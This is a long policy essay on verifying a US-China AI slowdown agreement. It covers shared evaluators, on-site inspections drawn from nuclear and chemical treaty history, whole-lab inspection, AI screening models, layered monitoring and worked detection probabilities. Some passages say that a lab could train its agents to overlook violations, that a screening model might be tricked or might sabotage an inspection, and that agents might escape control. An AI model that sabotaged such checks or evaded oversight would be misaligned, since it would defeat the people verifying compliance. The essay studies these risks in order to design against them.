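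The October terms have narrower redaction categories, but these still include information about model architectures. An agreement could go further by guaranteeing an evaluator the right to publish one of three verdicts, "kept", "broken" or "could not determine", within a fixed number of days. Everybody would notice if a company redacted a verdict that short. METR's record on timing is mixed. It published its study of Anthropic's acceleration a week after the work ended, but its findings on the Hugging Face attack came out more than six weeks after the period they covered.

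### Why a rival state may not be satisfied

A shared evaluator might be enough for two American labs. Both could help choose it, and each would know from its own evaluation how thorough the evaluator was. A lab that suspected a whitewash could complain to courts and regulators with authority over both labs. The evaluator could also tell each lab only whether the other was keeping the agreement, so the labs wouldn't have to exchange secrets directly, which antitrust law might forbid.

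The Chinese government has none of these reasons for trust. METR is an American organisation, and Beijing would have to consider whether Washington might pressure METR to stay silent about a breach or use it to gather intelligence. Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence applies especially to Chinese labs, which are among the developers it least wants to help. Evaluators at six companies would also know nothing about a secret US government project elsewhere.

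The same clean report can therefore persuade one rival and not another. Suppose a competing lab and a foreign government are each 40% confident that Anthropic is keeping an agreement. Both think the evaluator would clear an honest company 95% of the time. The lab thinks the evaluator would clear a cheating company 30% of the time, while the government thinks it would do so 80% of the time because it suspects the evaluator of covering for its own side. After a clean report, the lab should be 68% confident and the government only 44%. In the assurance game described earlier, where slowing down is worthwhile above 50% confidence, the lab would slow down and the government would keep racing.

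Better access for METR would not do much to reassure the Chinese government, because its doubt is about whose side METR is on. Washington would presumably have the same doubt about a Chinese evaluator inside a Chinese lab. Either government would probably want to send its own inspectors, or at least check the evidence with instruments it trusts.

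## Foreign inspectors on site

Inspectors sent by either government could work in one of three ways. In a routine inspection, they visit a declared site, on a schedule or at short notice, to confirm what the host has declared. In a challenge inspection, they go to a place that another party suspects, whether or not the host has declared it. In a continuous inspection, they stay for months or years and watch a site or its gates.

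Managed access can limit what inspectors see in all of these. The host may cover equipment, lock papers away or close rooms that hold unrelated secrets, but it must still give the inspectors some way to answer a question the parties agreed on beforehand. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, one such question was how many warheads a particular missile carried. The host covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

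### What earlier inspectors could do

Disagreement over the number of on-site inspections helped prevent a full ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three visits a year. Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had already reduced its request from between 12 and 20 visits to between eight and ten.

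Part of the quarrel was a misunderstanding about how many visits the Americans had offered. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four in conversations held without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The department's *Editorial Note* lists ten further meetings in January 1963, which ended without agreement. At one of them, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko argued that the Americans' readiness to halve their number proved that the number had never had a basis.

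Washington later asked for seven visits. A newspaper report from April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a compromise of about 30 visits spread over seven years. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his original offer. In August the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

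Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from seismology. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose five of a country's 30 unexplained tremors in a year were secret tests. Inspecting three tremors at random would find at least one test 43% of the time, and inspecting seven would do so 76% of the time. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 10% and 23%. Whether four more visits were worth having depended on how much cheating a government feared and how much spying it expected from the inspectors.

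The superpowers accepted far more in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which they agreed to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) describes how the inspections began. From 1 July 1988, each side had 60 days for baseline inspections to check the other's initial declaration. American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, an average of more than two a day. Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Escorts from the host country accompanied every team. The two countries had the right to more than 340 inspections in the first year, and the United States expected to need up to 400 people and over $120 million a year for its share of the work.

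Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants. For 13 years, the Americans lived at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets in Utah, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, but they couldn't enter the plant, as Scher and colleagues point out. These inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

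New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only undeployed ones. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused American visits, complaining that sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

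The dispute that ended these inspections was mostly about Ukraine, so an AI agreement could lose its inspectors for reasons unrelated to AI. Losing them would also weaken an AI agreement faster than a nuclear one. Nuclear arsenals change slowly, and satellites can track many of the changes, but an AI lab can produce several generations of models in three years.

The strongest formal right to inspect belongs to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever used this right. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that challenges go unused when a great power backs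 the violator. For an AI treaty, they propose that an anomaly in the monitoring data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, includes a similar right. A host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the team. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it.

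### Counting missiles and reading code

Before inspectors enter a chemical plant, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. This barely hinders the inspectors, because they can still take a chemical sample. In an AI lab, logging off the computers would hide most of the evidence.

The physical part of an AI inspection would closely resemble earlier inspections. Inspectors can count racks, compare the cabling with a declaration and watch what leaves the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable today, though too labour-intensive to replace continuous monitoring.

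The comparison with missiles is much weaker for what runs on the chips. Moving a missile takes a truck and a crew, and satellites may detect the move. A lab could send a two-terabyte model over an ordinary ten-gigabit connection in 27 minutes and delete the original even faster. A day's notice would be far too long, then, unless the lab had to preserve its records from the moment of the request or had already given the inspectors hashes of them.

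The evidence from AI inspections is also more useful to a rival. Counting covered warheads doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one, but an inspector who reads a new training method can remember it and take it home. Violations are also harder to define. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, while the same computing cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They also note that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that negotiators would have to keep revising the rules.

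### The proposal to inspect whole labs

In August 2026, AI Frontiers proposed whole-lab inspection, a plan for a slowdown that needs no new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's frontier labs and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could enforce rules that power sensors can't check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without a person, or a list of the skills that post-training may improve.

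The case for foreign inspectors depends on four premises: that inspectors would notice forbidden work in the labs, that a state couldn't hide a large project elsewhere, that rivals can already steal most of what inspectors would see, and that the danger is great enough for both governments to agree.

### Noticing forbidden work

An AI Frontiers article compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the air traffic controller noticing. Labs already log their experiments and computing jobs, and the article says most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, so a host would mainly have to let inspectors read existing systems. This argument is convincing for large training runs.

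It is less so for the work of AI agents, because there is so much of it. At the rate assumed earlier for a group of 128 chips, 10,000 chips running research agents would produce about 675 billion tokens a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read perhaps 160,000 tokens, so reading everything would take about four million people.

AI Frontiers proposes having AI systems do most of the reading. Suppose the agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, of which 20 are forbidden, and a screening model flags 90% of the forbidden tasks and 1% of the permitted ones. It would flag about 1,020 tasks, including 18 violations. Fifty inspectors could check them all by examining about 20 each a day. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of permitted tasks instead, each inspector would have about 100 to examine a day.

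Both sides would also have to trust the screening model. The article suggests that inspectors could use the company's own agents, but a company that wanted to cheat could train its agents to overlook violations. Scher warns that a lab might also trick the screening model, or that the model might sabotage the inspection. If the inspectors brought their country's best proprietary model, they would carry its weights into a rival's building. A model that anyone can download would avoid that problem, and inspectors could test it by mixing known examples of forbidden work into what it reads.

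Small experiments may never appear in a lab's logs. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent to develop, and a small group could do such work in an ordinary office. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a lab would eventually have to try them on a big cluster. Inspectors could require the code for every large run and look for methods whose origin the lab couldn't explain. These checks wouldn't stop the research, but they would make the results harder to use.

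To recognise new methods, inspectors need to know nearly as much as the people who invent them. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to match the labs' salaries. Thirty inspectors at each of 12 labs, paid $1 million each, would cost $360 million a year, which is little compared with what the labs spend on chips.

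Finding suitable inspectors would be harder than paying them. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both governments, the officials who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. Many inspectors would therefore have to come from AI companies, and some would want to return to them. An American engineer inspecting a lab in Shenzhen might have worked for one of its competitors, and an inspector skilled enough to recognize a valuable technique could also remember it.

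### Projects outside the labs

Inspectors inside known labs can't see a project elsewhere. AI Frontiers considers it fairly easy to expose one with chip accounting, satellite images and electricity records, but the evidence on hidden clusters supports this only for very large projects. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that little research exists on how well a state could actively conceal a site.

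A government can also keep inspectors out of a known site. When the article appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that national security agencies would classify their sites. The reply published alongside AI Frontiers' proposal was that refusing inspection would itself justify coercion, including sabotage. It compared such sites to uranium enrichment plants, where states that shut out nuclear inspectors risk sanctions or even attack.

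This comparison works poorly for the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so attacking a data centre would be extremely dangerous, and both have military computers that they would keep secret even if they were obeying the agreement. Kennedy faced the same difficulty. He conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur near a highly sensitive defence installation, called this a real problem, and hoped for some arrangement.

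Scher and colleagues suggest that, at sensitive sites, the parties rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. This is more realistic than threatening sabotage, but it weakens inspection where a government would be most likely to put a secret project. The parties could reduce the danger by limiting the number of chips at such sites, although under a very strict training limit even 1,000 chips would be too many.

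### Secrets that rivals may already have

AI Frontiers argues that letting a rival's experts read a lab's code would change little, because states can bribe employees, break into networks or hide spyware in hardware, and because staff change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on company chat. Some evidence supports this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level that would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that Chinese companies and the Communist Party were waging an "escalating campaign to steal and subvert American AI".

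But legal access is very different from suspected theft. An inspector would get current records and could ask the people who wrote them what they meant, while a thief often gets only fragments and can't be sure what is missing. A thief may lose access when the victim finds and fixes the security flaw, but the host would have a legal duty to keep letting inspectors in. Mahmood also put China about seven months behind the United States. If theft had already given Chinese labs everything useful, the gap might be smaller, although China's shortage of chips could explain much of it.

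Giving foreign inspectors access would also require changes to the law. Scher and colleagues explain that under American export controls, a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even within the United States. Companies would probably fight an exemption for Chinese inspectors. According to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

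The proposal would be more convincing if inspectors saw less. They wouldn't need a new model's weights or most of its code to check whether a lab had used it too early. Scher describes automated reviews that could report that code breaks a particular rule without showing the code to a human inspector. Belfield suggests that data centre inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

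These are forms of managed access. Daley argues that whatever the host hides leaves the inspectors less certain, while better analytical tools help them detect violations but also deduce more secrets from the same data. For each rule, the parties would have to balance detection against secrecy, much as Washington and Moscow tried to do in 1963. How much each country revealed would also depend on which was ahead.

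### A danger both governments recognise

Mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or agents that escape control would harm both countries, no matter who built the systems. AI Frontiers infers that each government would want to know that the other was being careful, and that a shock at home could quickly produce the political will for inspections. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly.

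The Cuban missile crisis is a mixed precedent for inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis had made a test ban easier to achieve, and less than ten months after the crisis the two sides signed a treaty, but they chose the version that needed no inspectors. American and Soviet teams began inspecting each other's missile sites only a quarter of a century later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy. A frightening AI incident could likewise lead to a quick agreement that covers only what outsiders can already observe and doesn't let inspectors into the labs.

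Even if both governments saw the same danger, one might see less benefit in stopping. Daley points out that a country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly. AI Frontiers replies that such a country couldn't race safely, because its rival could steal its research, sabotage its training runs or cut off its chip supplies. These threats give the leading country a reason to negotiate, but it might equally respond by guarding its labs more closely. So far, neither government has publicly asked for inspectors in the other's labs.

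### One inspection, from notice to report

Suppose an agreement forbids labs from using a new model in capabilities research for its first 60 days. The Chinese government suspects that an American lab has broken this rule and requests a challenge inspection at nine o'clock on a Monday. The lab must immediately stop deleting records. By ten o'clock it has submitted hashes of its job logs and code, so that inspectors can detect any later changes.

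A team of ten inspectors, the same size as an INF Treaty inspection team, arrives on Tuesday morning. Both governments have approved every member. Six are AI engineers, two know how to inspect a data centre and two are interpreters. They leave their phones and computers at the entrance, and American officials escort them.

The lab has run 20,000 jobs since it finished the model. The inspectors select the 100 that used the most compute and another 300 at random. If 1% of the remaining jobs broke the rule, the random sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A screening model that both governments have tested reads the code and the agents' instructions for all 400. For each job it gives only a number and one of three results: permitted, forbidden or unclear. It clears 388 jobs and marks 12 as unclear. The inspectors read the records of those 12 in a locked room, where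 their notes must stay.

On Wednesday they interview eight people: the head of training, the manager of the job queue and six researchers chosen at random. A company lawyer and an American official are present. The inspectors may ask who used the new model and for what, but not how it works. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews fail if people can lie without being caught, so the inspectors question members of the same project separately and compare their answers with the logs.

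The lab withholds the model's weights, customers' data and the design of its next model, but whenever it withholds something, it has to offer the inspectors another way to answer their question. To show which model a job used, for example, it lets a sealed machine compare the hash of the model's weights with the hash the lab declared. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

By Thursday evening the lab has explained 11 of the 12 jobs. The remaining job used 2,000 chips for nine hours. The lab says it was a safety test, but refuses to show the test questions because they describe cyberattack methods it developed for the US government. Instead, it offers a list of everyone who received the results. The inspectors don't accept this, because a safety researcher could have passed the results to colleagues who work on capabilities.

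The lead inspector and the lead escort both sign the report on Friday, as their INF counterparts did. It gives the size and duration of the disputed job, which both sides agree on, followed by the lab's explanation and the inspectors' objection. An annex lists everything the lab withheld and what it offered instead. The inspectors report that they found no violation but could not determine the purpose of one job.

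Under the timetable that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States has five days to clarify the matter if China formally raises it. After that, China can ask the executive council for help. At the training speed assumed earlier, the unexplained job could have performed about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of the post-training limit in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The council might decide to tolerate one job of that size, but four would add up to the limit.

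## Combining monitoring with inspections

The inspectors at the American lab couldn't clear the last job because they had only the lab's word for who had received its results. If network taps had been recording traffic between the data centre and the lab's offices, they could have checked the list of recipients against the records. Taps alone wouldn't have settled the matter, since somebody would still have had to ask the recipients what they did with the results. A complete system would use monitoring and inspections together, in roughly seven steps:

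| Step | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Each party lists its chips, sites and large jobs | Specific claims that others can test |
| Baseline visit | Inspectors count the chips and install sensors and taps | Evidence that the list of chips was correct on that day |
| Continuous monitoring | Instruments and job records show what the chips are doing | Early warning, and evidence that the declaration is still correct |
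| Anomaly | A reading doesn't fit the declaration | A reason to look at one site more closely |
| Clarification | The host explains the reading and supplies records | A cheap way to clear up false alarms |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit the suspected site, whether or not the host declared it | Evidence that the host didn't select, and a test of completeness |
| Finding | The checkers report what they found and what they couldn't determine | A basis for the other parties' decisions |

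### The logic of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's safeguards work similarly. Their objective is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", in the treaty language quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

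In states that have accepted full safeguards, the IAEA looks for declared material that has gone missing, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. An AI inspectorate would look for missing chips, undeclared jobs on declared chips, and undeclared clusters. Missing chips would mean the country's declaration was incorrect, while undeclared jobs or clusters would mean it was incomplete.

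Every later count starts from the baseline visit, so if a party hides 10,000 chips before then, its chip accounts can still balance for years. The IAEA began a programme to strengthen its checks that states had declared all their nuclear material only in 1993, and a model protocol giving it wider legal powers followed in 1997. An AI agreement meant to last a few years would need such powers from the start.

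Safeguards also cover material diverted "for purposes unknown", so, as the IAEA explains, inspectors don't have to work out what a state did with the material. With a similar clause in a slowdown agreement, the inspectors wouldn't have had to show that the unexplained job was capabilities research, because any unexplained job above a certain size would be a breach. This would close a loophole, but it would be hard on an honest host with military secrets. Negotiators could soften the rule by allowing each party a small amount of unexplained work.

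Most anomalies should not lead to a challenge inspection. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses that become more expensive and intrusive. Checkers first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts, as in earlier arms control. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they use their ordinary methods more intensively at that site, for example by re-running more jobs or interviewing more people. They can then ask for more detail than "pass" or "fail" from automated tests, or for permission to read the code themselves. In an emergency, they can demand that the host switch off a cluster while they investigate. Closer investigation also inconveniences the host, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

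The United States and China have no such commission for AI. They could send questions about anomalies through their planned channel for AI incidents, but they would also have to commit to answering them.

A finding must also identify who was responsible, which could be a cloud company's customer, the cloud company or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and governments to report violations on their own territory. If a government reported a violation promptly, the other side would have less reason to suspect it of complicity. Failing to report it would count against the government, although an honest government might not have noticed the violation.

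### Three designs

Researchers have proposed different ways to combine these methods. Baker and colleagues' July 2025 design is meant to establish whether a party did the work it declared, whether that work obeyed the rules, whether its known clusters did anything else, and whether it has other clusters. It would use six layers of evidence: security features built into the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The designers want each layer, once fully developed, to be able to answer all four questions, so that the system still works if one layer fails.

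Baker and colleagues class inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement to the six layers, along with satellite images and financial audits, because a determined state could evade them. Inspectors would still have other work, such as interviewing staff and checking equipment for signs of tampering.

Several of the six layers could fail for the same reason. Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources all become less useful if a government can keep the people involved loyal or afraid. The three technical layers all depend on equipment that the host hasn't sabotaged, and they aren't ready to withstand a state's attempts to defeat them. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely mainly on the three human layers.

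Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose a first layer of monitoring and a second layer of inspections. A global network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud service use, plus any readings companies volunteer. Inspections could be routine, requested by a state or prompted by an anomaly. Certain anomalies in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

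Across 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The organisation for the nuclear test ban, for example, has a monitoring network of 337 facilities. These figures don't show that monitoring detected more cheating, since an organisation with many members may use it simply because it has too many sites to visit.

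In the same data, the parties sent their own inspectors in 95% of cases under bilateral treaties. The Uppsala design is for a treaty with many members and its own inspectorate, so the United States and China would probably have to adapt it if they wanted to start quickly. Its first layer would also be much better at finding an undeclared data centre than at determining what a declared one was being used for.

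*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), sorts the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, oversight relies on people with access, such as auditors and inspectors, while infrastructure means checks built into chips and data centres. Proof-based methods presumably include zero-knowledge proofs.

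Lawfare suggests that under a US-Chinese treaty, each party could run an agreed program on its private data and share only a result that the other can verify. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, existing chips can do this on a limited scale for calculations that aren't very sensitive, but the most sensitive ones would require serious investment in secure data centres.

Proofs may be easier for Beijing to accept than foreign inspectors because they reveal much less information. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for cryptographic proof, records that reveal tampering, and tests that third parties can repeat. The Chinese government has not adopted this view. A proof covers only the data that a party submits, so it can't rule out an undeclared second cluster.

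Shih and colleagues call their three approaches complementary and say that some are more mature than others. Their scheme sorts methods but doesn't prescribe an order for using them. The Uppsala design does, and Baker and colleagues' four questions are the best way to check it for gaps. A practical system could combine a monitoring network for choosing where to look, proofs for routine questions about declared work, and inspectors for whatever remained unclear.

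It is uncertain how soon combining monitoring with inspections could work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of intense work. Their scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres and a shared facility, checked by both sides, where computers could examine private data. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that labs can train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

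### How much four methods catch together

Combining methods can make a weak system much stronger, but how much stronger depends on whether the methods fail for the same reasons. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a lab secretly trains a model at a declared site. Chip counters have a 30% chance of detecting this, a power meter 50%, whistleblowers 30% and a random inspection 40%. If the four methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss the training is

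0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.147

so together they catch about 85% of such violations.

The weak assumption here is that the methods detect violations independently. A lab that disguised its training to evade the power meter would probably evade the chip counters too. If the counters caught nothing that the meter missed, the chance of a miss would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21, and the system would catch 79% of violations. In the extreme case, where the meter catches every violation that any other method catches, all four methods together would catch 50%, the same as the meter alone.

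Some combinations of methods detect more cheating than they would if each method worked independently, because avoiding one method can expose a cheater to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre from satellites by building it underwater. Few companies know how to do that, so the state might have to involve outsiders who could reveal the project.

The 85% figure also applies only to declared sites. If the lab moved its training to an undeclared site, whistleblowing would be the only method left, and the chance of detection would fall to 30%.

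### How often an alarm is right

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 declared sites, ten of them cheating. Monitoring catches 85% of the cheating sites in each round of checks and raises a false alarm at 5% of the honest ones. Inspectors visit every site with an alarm. They recognise 90% of real violations and wrongly report a violation at 2% of honest sites.

| Stage | Cheating sites | Honest sites | Share that are cheating |
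|---|---|---|---|
| All declared sites | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Sites with an alarm | 8.5 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Sites where inspectors report a violation | 7.7 | 1.0 | 89% |

Only about 15% of alarms come from cheating sites, even though the monitoring is fairly accurate, because honest sites outnumber cheating ones 99 to 1. After follow-up inspections, about 89% of reported violations are real. But the inspections also clear some cheating sites, so the whole system catches 77% of them, compared with the 85% that set off an alarm.

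Checkers could instead reduce false alarms by acting only when at least two of the four methods agree. If the methods are independent and equally likely to raise a false alarm, about 84% of alarms would then be real, but the system would catch only 48% of the cheats. Sending inspectors after any single warning does better on both measures, although it costs more.

The 89% figure also depends on inspectors not making the same mistakes as the sensors. A site that looks suspicious on a power meter because it runs large batches of similar jobs may look suspicious to an inspector for the same reason. If inspectors wrongly reported 10% of the honest sites that had set off an alarm, only 61% of their reports would be right.

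Monitoring is also useful when it finds no violation. The IAEA notes that distrust can itself be a reason for a state to want nuclear weapons, and that inspections help to dispel it. Suppose a government is 50% confident that a rival's main site is honest. With the error rates above, one round without an alarm should raise its confidence to 86%, and a second to 98%. Two rounds would therefore be enough for the cautious players in the assurance game from the beginning, who needed to be more than 90% sure. However, the second round should raise confidence much less if a trick that worked on the sensors once would work again.

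### What should trigger an inspection

Automatic triggers spare governments from accusing each other, but most alarms are false. If monitoring produced 58 alarms every month, as in the example, and each triggered an inspection, there would be nearly 700 inspections a year. That is about twice what the INF Treaty allowed in its first year, and far more than the 20 per country in MIRI's draft agreement. An alarm should therefore trigger a request for clarification, with an inspection following automatically if the explanation is inadequate or late.

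Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an agreement with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and argues that it could work without trust between the two countries. In the example, a brake that engaged on the first alarm would stop almost six honest sites for every cheating one. It would make more sense to reserve such brakes for the largest clusters, where a few days' delay in stopping a violation could matter most.

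A party that knows exactly what sets off an alarm can keep its violations just below the threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the monitoring methods, so that everyone can test them, and keeping others secret. Random visits to sites that haven't set off an alarm would also help, and would give inspectors some idea of how much the monitoring misses.

The opposite tactic is to cause many harmless anomalies until the inspectors are too busy to investigate a real violation. An agreement could discourage this by making the host pay for inspections above a certain number.

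Somebody still has to decide which monitoring results should trigger an inspection, and this is a political decision as well as a technical one. It is probably easier to make while negotiating the agreement, when neither side knows whose site will be flagged first.

### Who interprets the data

The two governments could read the data themselves or give the job to an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a neutral inspectorate's findings would be harder to dismiss as political. Baker and colleagues see the same advantage but expect such a body to take longer to set up. It would also lack the intelligence a major state can gather, unless governments shared theirs. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

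A joint commission seems more realistic for a two-party agreement that has to start soon. Each side's experts could analyse the same data, and an anomaly would go to clarification if either side still found it suspicious. The commission would report facts, such as the size of a job and what the host refused to show, and leave the response to the governments. The IAEA divides the work in a similar way, usually referring apparent violations to the UN Security Council.

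Fixed programs, people or AI systems could do the analysis. A fixed program can protect secrets well, but its programmers have to foresee every kind of evidence. People can follow up on something unexpected, but they also remember what they see. An AI system could design new tests during the analysis and then have its memory wiped. In 2025, however, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI systems would be reliable enough. Scher and Thiergart likewise suggest that AI tools could classify jobs without leaking sensitive data.

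Such a tool is probably best used at first to sort alarms. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real alarms in the example and dismisses 80% of the false ones. Inspectors would then visit about 18 sites instead of 58, and nearly eight of those 18 would be cheating. However, about one more cheat would escape, lowering the share caught by the whole system from 77% to 69%.

Each side might insist on using its own tool. If inspectors followed up every alarm that either tool kept, a cheat would have to fool both. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, the two tools together would keep 99% of the real alarms, but inspectors would have to visit about 26 sites. However, two models trained on similar data might well miss the same violations, so people should also check a random sample of the alarms that the tools dismiss.

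### How fast a finding must come

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. The IAEA compares the time it needs to notice a diversion with the time a state needs to turn the material into parts for a bomb. It estimates this conversion time at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for such material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Material that is nearly ready for a bomb therefore needs more frequent checks.

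For AI, the corresponding time runs from the start of a violation until the violator gains an advantage that the other side can't easily undo. Chips without a model are a little like low-enriched uranium, because the violator still has a lot to do. A finished model that a lab has agreed not to use yet is more like plutonium metal, because the lab could start using it for research within hours.

A finding might take about 11 days: one for the alarm, five for clarification and five from the request for an inspection to the report. At the training speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. That is nearly four times the limit in MIRI's draft, but less than 4% of a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Eleven days would also use up most of a 14-day waiting period. The procedure is fast enough for a mild limit on training and probably for a 60-day wait, but a very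 strict limit would need a much faster procedure or a pause at the suspected site while the inspectors worked.

Checkers would have to keep a running total of unexplained computing work as well as watch for sudden changes, because a violation can be spread over months. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes a little at a time. Similarly, a site that secretly used 100 of its 10,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and no single day would look very unusual.

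With a limited budget, checkers may have to choose between frequent checks and thorough ones. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a wide range of opinion on this question among nuclear experts. The better choice depends on how long the violation lasts. Suppose a quick check every week has a 30% chance of catching a violation under way, and a thorough check every four weeks has an 80% chance. If the violation lasts eight weeks, the weekly checks catch it 94% of the time and the thorough ones 96%. If it lasts only two weeks, the weekly checks catch it 51% of the time and the thorough ones 40%, because half the time no thorough check takes place before it ends. These figures assume that each weekly check is independent of the last and that a finished violation leaves no trace. Good records would make the thorough check more attractive, but its result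 might come too late.

Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA doesn't have the resources to meet its timeliness goals at every facility, and that there is little evidence it has ever prevented a diversion in time. AI monitoring could be faster, because sensors can report within minutes and the main chip clusters are in far fewer places than the world's nuclear material. But faster sensors won't help much if diplomats take weeks to agree on what an anomaly means. Baker and colleagues point out that detecting a violation a few hours sooner has little value when clarification and political decisions take days.

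How much warning a country needs also depends on how valuable a lead in AI would be. War on the Rocks considers an agreement between the United States and China that requires each to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Both would plausibly want such warning if they expected AI development to continue and thought that a small, temporary lead wouldn't give either a lasting monopoly. If a secret lead of a few weeks could become permanent, discovering a violation after 11 days might leave too little time to respond, and the agreement would have to prevent violations rather than just detect them.

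## Whether the same checks weigh equally on each side

Identical checks can harm one country far more than the other. A Chinese engineer who reads code at a leading American lab may learn how to train a better model. An American engineer doing the same at a Chinese lab may learn less about AI, but may also notice military activity in the next building.

People who ask for "equal" checks can mean different things:

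- Identical access. Each side gets the same number of visits, to the same kinds of site and under the same rules.
- Reciprocal access. Each side gives up something different that the other wants. One might open its labs, for example, and the other its chip factories.
- Equal assurance. Each side ends up equally confident that the other is complying, however many visits or sensors that takes.

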